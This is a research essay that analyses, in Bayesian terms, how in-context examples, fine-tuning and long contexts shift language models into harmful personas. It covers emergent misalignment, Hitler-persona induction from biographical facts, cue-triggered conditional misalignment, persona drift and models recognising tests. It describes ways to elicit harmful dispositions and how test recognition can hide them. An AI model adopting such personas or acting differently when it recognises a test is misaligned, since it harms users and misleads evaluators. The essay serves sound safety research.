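Suppose a prompt contains answers about the assistant's own life, such as its birthplace and favourite music, and all of them are true of one famous person. A predictor could explain these answers in three ways. The code lengths here are invented for illustration.

- **The default assistant** almost always replies that it has no birthplace, so a specific personal answer takes 10 bits.
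- **A list of exceptions** keeps the assistant but adds a rule for each question, such as "if someone asks where you were born, say Austria". Each rule takes 8 bits, 2 to mark the exception and 6 to pick one of 64 plausible answers. The answer itself then takes none.
- **The famous person** takes 27 bits to single out, after which each answer takes only 2.

| Examples | Default assistant | List of exceptions | Famous person |
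|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 35 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 37 |
| 6 | 60 | 48 | 39 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 47 |

The list gives the shortest code for up to four examples. At five, the persona's code is 3 bits shorter, so the odds are 8 to 1 in its favour, and at six they are 512 to 1. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, call this a Bayesian Occam's razor effect. The broad hypothesis is favoured here because one familiar person is simpler than a long list of unrelated rules.

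The switch also affects questions that the examples don't cover. A list of exceptions has no entry for "What would you do as ruler of the world?", so the model would still answer as the default assistant. After switching to the famous person, it could answer with that person's views, so harmless biographical facts could change its answers about ethics.

The effect requires facts that all fit one person. If ten answers came from ten different people, the list would still take 80 bits, but no single person would fit more than one or two of the answers.

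*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tested a similar trade-off in image classifiers. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They could use the digit's colour or its shape; shape was more complex but predicted the answer better. The two-part code favours colour when there are few training images and shape when there are many, and the networks' choices changed in the same way. However, these networks learned by changing their weights, so the result doesn't show that a language model makes the same trade-off within a prompt.

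### Harmless facts about a historical figure

Berczi and colleagues tested the idea with biographical questions and answers about Adolf Hitler. Each fact, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, was harmless and didn't identify him on its own. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a varying number of these facts, then asked it one of five questions about its identity, such as its name or year of birth, or one of five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

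Half of the identity answers matched Hitler after about six facts, and the formula of Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curve well. The average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. The size of this drop is uncertain because the same post also gives Llama a score of only 20 to 30 after 32 facts and doesn't explain how the two figures relate. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, because the persona had little effect on many questions about AI and society. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates after fine-tuning are sensitive to the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds. A score from five questions is sensitive to these choices too.

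Other models responded differently. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity in up to about 90 per cent of answers, but its alignment score fell only to 70 to 80. Qwen3 Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. Which models were more susceptible also depended on the persona. With facts about the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44 per cent of the time after a single example set in 1984. Llama gave them only about 30 per cent of the time after 32 examples. Susceptibility therefore depends on both the model and the persona, as one would expect if each persona has its own description length in each model.

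In a follow-up paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models. Identity adoption passed 50 per cent within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but when given harmful personas, they expressed those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80 per cent. The misalignment therefore came from the person described, not from the biographical format or the length of the prompt.

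In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much slower adoption in the same Llama model. They used ten historical figures and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Average identity adoption was 10 per cent at 6 facts, 25 per cent at 10 and 50 per cent at 32. This average combines the more famous characters, which reached 80 to 100 per cent, with the more obscure ones, which stayed at 0.

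Fame probably lowers L, and it may also raise d, because the model knows more about a famous person and each fact in the prompt fits better. The curves alone can't separate these effects, but researchers could estimate d independently by comparing the probability of each biographical answer when the system prompt names the person and when it doesn't. Multiplying that estimate by six would give L for Hitler in Llama, and they could then check whether L is larger for less famous people.

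### Facts that change nothing

Berczi and colleagues also tested sets of facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, and these three sets produced essentially no shift, even with 90 examples. Yet Sturgeon and colleagues note that fine-tuning on archaic bird names can make a model answer like someone from the 19th century.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that a shift requires a coherent persona that is well represented in the pretraining data. The bird names allow another explanation. The only obvious narrow summary of a biography is the person it describes, but the bird examples fit a 19th-century speaker and the short rule "use old names for birds" equally well. If a broad disposition and a narrow rule give the examples the same probability, more examples can rule out the default but can't change the odds between the two. Suppose the 19th-century speaker has a description length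 of 15 bits and the narrow rule one of 10. The odds are then 32 to 1 in favour of the rule, whether there is one example or 90, and the probability of the broad persona never exceeds about 3 per cent. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model has a more probable narrow explanation, even if it represents the broad persona well.

For answers like those in the prompt, d measures the difference between the target and the default, while for unrelated questions it has to measure the difference between the broad disposition and its closest narrow rival, which can be zero. In that case, a prompt may have a switching point for bird names but none for 19th-century attitudes.

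Only different examples can help distinguish a set of narrow rules from a broad persona. A few 19th-century answers about medicine or travel would require more narrow rules, but the same persona would cover them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar effect in fine-tuning, where spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over more subjects increased misalignment on unrelated questions.

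### From bad advice to general misalignment

The best-known case of narrow training having broad effects comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes praised Nazis. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

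Bayes' rule gives a simple reason for this difference. A well-meaning assistant would hardly ever give insecure code to someone who had asked for working code, so doing so is evidence of bad intent. If a teacher asks for an insecure example, good and bad assistants would both provide one, so the log-ratio is close to zero and the code is little evidence of intent.

Betley and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect with examples in a prompt. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) later did so in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. In the first version of their paper, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers 2 to 17 per cent of the time after 64 narrow examples, and up to 58 per cent of the time after 256. In a later version, which covers four model families, the rates were 1 to 24 per cent after 16 examples, and some misalignment appeared after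 only 2. These ranges combine different models and subjects, so they can't be treated as points on one learning curve.

The insecure code may have contributed to the earlier failure. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote fine-tuning data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. The misalignment rate was on average 52.5 per cent lower with the code format. If code is also weak evidence in a prompt, a few dozen examples might not be enough to shift the model's behaviour. But nobody has shown that this explains the failure, and the models differed too.

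Biographical facts seem to shift a model with fewer examples than bad advice does. Six facts about Hitler were enough to make Llama claim to be him half the time, while dozens of examples of harmful advice often left most answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Part of the reason may be that a short, narrow description, "an assistant that gives bad medical advice", is enough to explain examples of bad medical advice. The comparison is rough because one measure counts claims of identity and the other counts harmful answers.

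### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and general misalignment directly in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data produced general misalignment, even though a narrow rule also fits the data. To get a model that was harmful only on the narrow subject, they added a KL divergence loss, which penalises changes to the model's other answers. The model could therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training didn't lead to it.

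The general solution had a lower loss, which means the training answers take fewer bits to encode. It was also more robust to small changes in the weights, so describing it requires less precise numbers. Its greater influence on predictions for pretraining text suggests that the model already used the general direction, which would then take fewer bits to specify. Soligo and colleagues did not combine these results into a single description length, so the argument supports the general solution's advantage but doesn't give its size in bits.

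In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong case, which agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although other training methods might still produce one.

The composition of the pretraining data sometimes matters too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial world in which models learned two variants of many tasks. The researchers aligned the models to the first variant, then trained them on the second variant of one task. If that task was hard, the second variant spread more to other tasks in models that had seen more of it in pretraining, rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the trained task. For an easy task, the spread stayed between 0.27 and 0.31. A larger share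 of the training data therefore doesn't reliably give a disposition a greater advantage over narrower ones.

Li and colleagues dispute that a general evil persona takes over. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil for prompts further from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A persona that had completely replaced the assistant should affect distant prompts as much as near ones.

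This is good evidence against an all-or-nothing switch in fine-tuning, but a Bayesian learner that considers rules of different breadth could produce the same decline. Suppose that, given the training data, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to an assistant that is harmful only about medicine, 0.3 to one that is harmful whenever it gives advice, and 0.4 to one that is harmful everywhere. The predicted rate of harmful answers is then 100 per cent for medical questions, 70 per cent for other advice and 40 per cent for everything else.

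Examples in a prompt didn't show this decline. Li and colleagues gave four models eight evil answers to varied questions, and the average correlation between distance and evil was +0.43, though it was close to zero in one model. Those eight examples covered several subjects, which ruled out most narrow rules, so we can't infer from this experiment how far examples from a single subject would generalise.

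Researchers also disagree about what the model represents internally. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared a direction in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, with a similarity of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects share. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. If different harmful datasets activate partly different dispositions, a single L for "the misaligned persona" would be too simple.

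### Counter-examples and triggers

Examples of the default disposition should lower the log-odds of the target. Berczi and colleagues tested this by mixing answers such as "As an AI, I don't have a physical form" in with the biographical facts, which slowed the shift to the Hitler persona. They also put these answers in the prompts of GPT-4.1 versions they had fine-tuned on the biographical facts. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and the answers recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99 per cent of the time, and the answers recovered only 14 per cent.

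Berczi and colleagues interpret further fine-tuning as a change in the prior. Taken at face value, the two identification rates correspond to log-odds of 1.3 and 6.6 bits, so the later model would need only about 5 more bits of counter-evidence. But 100 answers are too few to distinguish 99 per cent from 99.99 per cent reliably, so the true gap may be much larger. Fine-tuning may also have reduced the evidence the model gets from each counter-example.

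In models fine-tuned for one or two passes, four or eight counter-examples made the Hitler persona more likely instead of less. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format was initially evidence for the persona, because it resembled the fine-tuning data, until the content of the answers outweighed it.

Counter-examples can also leave a persona in place and teach the model when to use it. Berczi and colleagues put equal numbers of biographical facts and normal assistant answers in a prompt and marked only the facts with special tags. Llama identified as Hitler in almost every answer to a tagged question but stayed closer to the normal assistant without tags. When they tagged the normal answers instead, the pattern reversed. The rule "use this persona only with tags" takes more bits to state than the persona alone, but it fits both kinds of example.

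The researchers also fine-tuned a model to adopt the persona only with tags. Tagged counter-examples reduced how often it identified as Hitler from 60 per cent to zero, while untagged ones raised it to 72 per cent. Normal answers without tags are what we would expect if the persona appears only with tags, so they aren't evidence against that rule.

Further training on harmless data is a common remedy for misalignment after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a few hundred harmless samples were enough to restore alignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model trained this way can pass ordinary tests and still become misaligned when a prompt contains cues from the original harmful training. The harmless examples may have confined the harmful disposition to prompts with those cues without making it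 less probable there. Tests for whether the disposition is gone therefore need to include the cues.

### Is the model only playing a role?

A reader tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment by putting 15 facts into a single user message. Llama replied that the user seemed to be assembling someone's biography, and guessed the person's era and country. The reader suspected that the model was following an implicit instruction to play a role. Berczi and colleagues answered that they had seen the same behaviour, and that persona induction from examples is "largely role-play".

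Under another hypothesis, role-play, the assistant is still the speaker but believes the user wants it to imitate someone. Role-play predicts the same biographical answers as the persona, so the examples can't distinguish the two. Suppose role-play takes 17 bits to single out, because assistants often receive such requests, and the persona takes 27. If each answer takes 2 bits under either hypothesis, role-play becomes more probable than the list of exceptions after 3 examples, whereas the persona needs 5. Role-play also remains 1,024 times as probable as the persona however many biographical facts follow. The measured N* would then be the number of examples needed to infer a request and identify the character, not the number needed to replace the assistant's values.

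Examples that a role-playing assistant would reject could separate the hypotheses. If the persona grants one kind of harmful request 90 per cent of the time and a role-playing assistant grants it only 10 per cent of the time, each example of compliance adds 3.2 bits of evidence for the persona, so four would close the 10-bit gap. The model could therefore adopt the persona's identity after a few harmless facts, but need a different and longer prompt before it complied with harmful requests.

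In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such a difference between identity and values. They measured how firmly a model spoke as a persona and how far its answers moved towards harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain.

| Method | Depth of persona | Shift in values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
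| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

With 32 examples, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. In the last two rows, the name alone produced less than a third of the shift in values, which shows how much depends on what the model thinks the user wants. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed with examples in the prompt.

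Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model by training a classifier to distinguish true from false statements by the model's activations. They then applied it to claims a historical figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. Prompts, examples and ordinary persona fine-tuning changed what the model said, but hardly changed how it represented the truth of these claims. In models with emergent misalignment, that representation changed much more. On a scale where 0 is the model's typical score for false statements and 1 its typical score for true ones, a misaligned Llama model's scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, compared with 0.05 for persona fine-tuning. The classifier may respond to plausibility instead of belief, but the misaligned model also defended its false claims more often when challenged, 56 per cent of the time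 compared with 14 per cent.

Answers given in role-play can still be harmful. Berczi and colleagues argue that role-play is still a form of persona induction, because many models adopt the character's typical behaviour along with the name. Afonin and colleagues examined misaligned reasoning that models produced before answering, and found that about two thirds of it justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona. They also found that telling models to put safety first reduced misalignment, while telling them to follow the context increased it.

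The clearest behavioural difference is in how the shift ends. In the *Personascope* tests, users could easily dismiss personas created by examples by asking the model to step out of character. With the invented code lengths above, 32 biographical facts favour the famous person over the default assistant by 229 bits, and one short request could hardly outweigh that. If the model is an assistant playing a role, the request doesn't have to outweigh the facts, because the role-play hypothesis includes stopping when the user asks.

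## How stable values are over a long deployment

### How improbable a disposition would have to be

The forecast gives the number of examples needed to bring out a disposition with a known prior. A developer may face the reverse problem: how low must the prior be if no prompt that fits into the context window is to bring the disposition out? In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the log-odds after N examples without steering are b + γN^(1−α). They stay below zero for every prompt of up to N examples if

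b < −γN^(1−α).

If each example has 100 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds 10,000 examples. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the initial natural log-odds must then be below −100. This limit corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or a description length of about 144 bits. The table gives the limit for other window sizes and discounts, again with γ = 1.

| Examples in the window | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
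|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | −32 | −10 | −6 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −178 | −32 | −16 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −1,000 | −100 | −40 |

These limits only keep the disposition's probability below 50%. To keep it below 1 in a million at the end of the window, the initial log-odds would have to be another 14 lower.

The figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since Bigelow and colleagues used at most 128 examples. The requirement could be much milder if old examples lose weight over time and the prior doesn't. If each new example reduced the weight of the earlier ones by 5 per cent, answers that fit, contributing 1.58 bits each, would never total more than 32 bits, so a prior below 2⁻³² would be enough for a prompt of any length.

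Sampling could not confirm a prior of 10⁻⁴⁴. A billion replies with no sign of the disposition would show only that its probability is below about 3 in a billion, or log-odds of about −20. Training can barely reduce a disposition this rare, because it adds almost nothing to the loss. Post-training can lower the prior of an unwanted persona, but the low-prior personas that Bigelow and colleagues studied still took over in post-trained models within 128 examples.

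Lowering the evidence per example looks more promising. If b is −7, a window of 10,000 examples is safe at α = 0.5 once γ is below 0.07, about a fourteenth of its original value. To get the same protection by changing only the prior, a developer would have to make the disposition about 10⁴⁰ times less probable. One way to lower γ might be to train the assistant on long prompts full of ruthless answers that end with a normal reply. Such prompts would be almost as likely under the default persona as under the ruthless one, so they would be weak evidence of which is present. But users also rely on examples to set a style or format, and the model might learn less from those too. Ordinary fine-tuning may not lower γ, since it left the scaling law unchanged in the experiments by Anil and colleagues.

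A developer who can edit activations has a third option. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in activation space that runs from the average of many characters the model plays to the default assistant. Its method, activation capping, raises the activations' component along this axis to a threshold whenever it falls below. Enough examples in a prompt can outweigh the constant that ordinary steering adds, but in principle this minimum holds however many examples there are. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The test prompts told the model to play a harmful character, though, so the results don't show how well capping works against thousands of examples.

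### When the model's own replies become evidence

In a long deployment, the model writes much of the text in its own context window. One ruthless reply could make another more likely, and this feedback would plausibly move the model further and further from its default.

For an exact Bayesian that samples its replies from its own predictions, it doesn't on average. If the predictor gives reply a with probability P(a), its posterior for the target afterwards is P(T)P(a | T)/P(a). The expected posterior is therefore

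Σ P(a) × P(T) P(a | T) / P(a) = Σ P(T) P(a | T) = P(T).

This is the martingale property again, applied to the disposition instead of the next answer.

Suppose the target has a prior of 1 per cent and gives the fitting answer with probability 0.9, while the default gives it with probability 0.3. The predictor gives a fitting answer 30.6 per cent of the time, which raises the target's posterior to 2.94 per cent. The other 69.4 per cent of the time, the posterior falls to 0.14 per cent. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, is exactly 1 per cent.

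Within a single conversation, the posterior does change, approaching either 0 or 1 as the replies add up and increasingly favour one disposition. Because the average must stay at 1 per cent, 1 conversation in 100 settles on the target and the other 99 settle on the default. A conversation that settles on the target typically passes a posterior of one half after about six replies. A standard inequality for martingales implies that at most 2 per cent of conversations ever reach one half, however long they last, including those that later settle on the default.

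A developer who tracked only averages would miss this, because the average share of fitting answers is 30.6 per cent at every turn. At the start, every conversation has that rate, but later a few have a rate of 90 per cent and the rest have 30 per cent. In a service with a million long conversations, 10,000 would end up with the target disposition even though no one had tried to bring it out.

### The Waluigi argument

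*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a widely read 2023 forum post, is much more pessimistic. It claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The name comes from the video-game character Luigi and his rival Waluigi. A "luigi" is the well-behaved character a developer wants, and a "waluigi" seems well-behaved but is really the opposite.

One reason given is that rules tend to appear where people break them. If a forum bans the discussion of pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing them. Another is that stories pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits. The third is that most of a character's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, goes to specifying its traits, such as politeness or honesty, while the direction of each trait takes perhaps a single bit. If specifying a character with five traits takes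 200 bits, five more are enough to reverse them all.

Taken literally, this would leave very little protection. At 1.15 bits per example, a gap of five bits closes after about five examples. But as the post notes, the relevant quantity is probably the negative logarithm of the model's prior, and post-training can make the reversed character rare however simple the reversal is. One commenter added that the reversal doesn't take up an especially small share of a prompt either. In a five-token example, the word "evil" accounts for a fifth or a third of the length, depending on which tokens one counts.

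Measurements give the claim mixed support. Arora and colleagues found that post-training lowered the prior for harmful personas, which is the opposite of what the post predicts. But Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training also makes bad behaviour easier to recognise. If so, the opposite of a trained character could become easier to elicit with examples, even though it had become less probable without them.

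The post also conjectures that models get stuck in the bad character, the waluigi, during a conversation. One bad reply rules out the good character, the luigi, because it never behaves badly, but a good reply is only weak evidence against the waluigi, which also behaves well most of the time. The post cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile in some early conversations and, in the examples the post's author had seen, did not become friendly again.

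Several commenters replied that this overlooks the good replies. In one of their examples, Luigi always answers A and Waluigi answers A or B with equal probability. Each starts with a probability of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so the chance of a B keeps falling, and the probability of ever seeing one is only 50 per cent. Another commenter made the same point about Solomonoff's mixture of computable predictors. Take one program that outputs only zeros and another that outputs random bits, and sample one bit at a time from the mixture, updating after each. The probability that the first n bits are all zero is

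(1 + 2⁻ⁿ)/2,

which approaches one half. This is the same as picking a program at the start and keeping it. Repeated sampling gives the bad character no extra chances.

The post's author accepted the correction and called the original argument "sloppy". An exact Bayesian with unlimited context does not drift, but the author and several commenters argued that a limited context window brings the drift back. If the model in the first example can see only its last ten answers, Waluigi's probability cannot fall below 1 in 1,025, its value after ten As. About half of all conversations begin with ten As. Each later answer is then a B with a probability of about 1 in 2,050, so half of these conversations also produce a B within roughly 1,400 further answers. If Waluigi gives only Bs after its first B, the window soon contains only Bs and the model never gives an A again.

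This problem is more serious the better the bad character hides. With a window of 50 answers instead of ten, the chance of a B falls by a factor of about 10¹², because every A in the window halves Waluigi's odds. But if the bad character has a prior of 1 per cent and reveals itself in only 1 reply out of 100, even 100 good replies reduce its odds by less than two thirds. With a window of 100 replies, about 1 reply in 27,000 would then reveal it, which is rare for a single user but not for an agent that runs for months.

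The second half of the argument, that the model never returns, has less support. The post's author conceded that other states, such as endlessly repeating a word, are just as hard to leave. Commenters reported that ChatGPT went back to refusing after a single forbidden answer and that Bing often recovered eventually. These were anecdotes about 2023 models, but *The Assistant Axis* describes a similar recovery. Qwen 3 32B, prompted to play a broker who helps with insider trading, gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, even though its earlier harmful replies were still in the context.

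### Altered sampling and real users

The no-drift result requires the model to sample each reply from its own predictions, but many applications change the sampling. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the most probable answer. Suppose the target again has a prior of 1 per cent, but the default gives the fitting answer 60 per cent of the time. The model then gives the fitting answer every time, because it is always the most probable. Each of these answers counts as 0.58 bits of evidence for the target, so after 12 replies the target is more probable than the default. This would happen in every conversation instead of 1 in 100.

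In the earlier example, where the default gives the fitting answer only 30 per cent of the time, the same setting would protect the default, because the model would give the other answer every time and become increasingly certain of its default. Altered sampling therefore reinforces whichever answer the default already gives more often. This could matter for mild tendencies such as flattery, which a default assistant often shows.

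The result fails more directly for user messages, which can cause drift on average because users have their own aims and don't just write what the model expects. If each message favours the target by one bit, seven messages raise its probability from 1 per cent to above 50 per cent. Users also decide when to stop. If 1 per cent of conversations settle on the target and last ten times as long as the others, they contain about 9 per cent of all replies.

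A model talking to itself comes closest to the case without users. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation with itself. An exact Bayesian wouldn't drift this way on average. *The Assistant Axis* attributes the drift in that experiment to attention decay, in which the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. The model then gives less weight to the evidence for its assigned persona, while the newer text keeps its weight.

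### Drift in conversations

*The Assistant Axis* measured drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever of three models played the user.

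The researchers then tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message added evidence to a running total, it should predict the movement better. The models seem to have responded mostly to the latest message, and drifted because the conversations became more emotional or more philosophical. However, the latest message also depends on the model's earlier replies, so their effects are hard to separate.

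Drift along the axis made harmful replies possible but didn't determine them. In another test, the model first played one of 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The first reply's distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Position on this axis is therefore not the log-odds of any particular persona.

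In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stable reference. In one task, Llama and Qwen models had to keep rewriting a text as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new instructions asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level that differed between models.

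They explain this with a restoring force, meaning that the higher the divergence, the more it tends to fall at the next turn. To estimate the force, they fitted a line to the change in divergence against its current value. The slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for the 8B version. But unrelated random numbers would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high number is normally followed by a lower one. The slopes for the two larger models therefore suggest that divergence at one turn hardly affects divergence at the next. This is still evidence against accumulation, but it is weak because each conversation in that task had only eight turns.

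Reminding the simulated customers of their goal reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. Reminders didn't help in every case, though. In the rewriting task, the estimated long-run divergence fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish this drift, in which a model loses track of its context, from a change in its values. For example, a model that stops following an instruction to write three bullet points may still refuse to help with a crime.

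### Arguments and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, came closer to measuring values. They asked models a question, had them debate or read, and then asked the same question again. The debates paired models from different companies and covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7 per cent of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, the figure was 72.7 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer less often, in 24.9 and 27.2 per cent of cases respectively.

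The models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. They read political books and articles of up to 80,000 words, then answered 51 survey questions about issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. When the models did their own research on the web, the figures were 1.7 to 10.8 per cent, perhaps because research agents keep short summaries in their context instead of whole books.

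Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a certain tool implied a position. GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6 per cent of cases after a debate. Its stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, but its choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test of stated beliefs could therefore miss a later change in behaviour.

The researchers tested which parts of the reading mattered by removing the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question. On a smaller set of topics, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and 83 to 90 per cent after reading them without those sentences. This would fit a Bayesian account in which the whole text is evidence about the kind of person whose views the model should express. In that case, a forecast that counted only the sentences on gun control would underestimate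 the shift on gun control.

These percentages are not switching points. Some answers might have changed if the researchers had asked again, and changing one's mind after a good argument is not a defect. But the results suggest that evidence accumulates when it all points the same way. Conservative texts generally produced larger shifts as their length increased from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, most of the shift came early, possibly because the models already leaned that way. The conversations in the two previous studies either had no consistent direction or involved only a conflict over style.

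*Model vs. User* (2026) found that the values models expressed changed over ten turns even without steering. In one condition with steering, the effect of steering faded in two of three models. In Llama 70B, it fell from 1.13 on the first turn to 0.40 on the tenth, while in Llama 8B it stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. If steering only shifted the prior, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, its effect on the log-odds would stay constant, although later text could still outweigh it.

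### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The researchers collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At various points, they copied the context, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled a standard assistant. Drift is the difference between this score and the score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

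With one long session as context, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing, while Fable 5.1 fell between them. Newer models are therefore not always more stable, and the result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

The drift was present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly over the rest of the session. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the models were responding to the kind of text rather than to a particular history. In Bayesian terms, the first part of a session seems to provide nearly all the evidence, and the rest mostly repeats it. A formula in which every example adds evidence, even at a discount, would predict that the drift keeps growing.

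When a session becomes too long, the agent replaces the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction should reduce drift if drift depends on the accumulated text, and increase it if losing old evidence makes the model less stable. Across 169 compactions, the average change was only −0.03 points.

An exchange of about 78 tokens restored the standard style in nearly all models. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and gave an example of the required format. On some strict formatting tasks, a similar exchange without the reminder worked just as well. The drift may therefore be a habit of style that any clear instruction interrupts. Two short messages would not be nearly enough to outweigh thousands of turns of independent evidence for another persona.

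Ding and colleagues measured style, and a stated preference for Python is not a change in values. The measured drift also depends on the judge. The main judge put Claude Sonnet 5's average drift over all sessions at 0.165 points, but the scores from five judges differed even in direction. Finally, the comparison of 23 models used a session that a Claude model had produced, so most of the models were responding to another model's replies. Whether each model would drift in response to its own replies is untested.

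### Models that recognise tests

A count of examples from a test applies to deployment only if the model responds to examples the same way in both. This is doubtful if the model can tell it is being tested. A prompt with 128 questions about whether the assistant would manipulate people does not look like an ordinary conversation. The questions in Ding and colleagues' study are also easy to recognise, because each begins by telling the model to set the coding task aside for something unrelated.

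Suppose a model behaves like its default whenever it recognises a test, which happens in 30 per cent of runs, and otherwise follows the formula with b = −7, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Its true switching point is 49 examples. Because the recognised runs never switch, the average reaches one half only when the posterior in the other runs is 0.71, which takes 63 examples. If the model recognises 45 per cent of tests, the measured switching point rises to 87 examples. At 50 per cent or more, the average never reaches one half, so the model looks completely stable.

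The distortion could grow with the number of examples, since a longer list is stronger evidence that the model is being tested. The curve might then rise at first and later level off or fall. Someone who fitted a formula to this curve could mistake the effect of test recognition for a large discount on later examples, or for a persona that rarely gives the fitting answer.

The measured count can also be too low, because a model that recognises a test may conclude that nobody will act on its answers and play the requested character more readily than it would with real users. The direction of the error probably depends on what post-training rewarded, so no general correction is possible.

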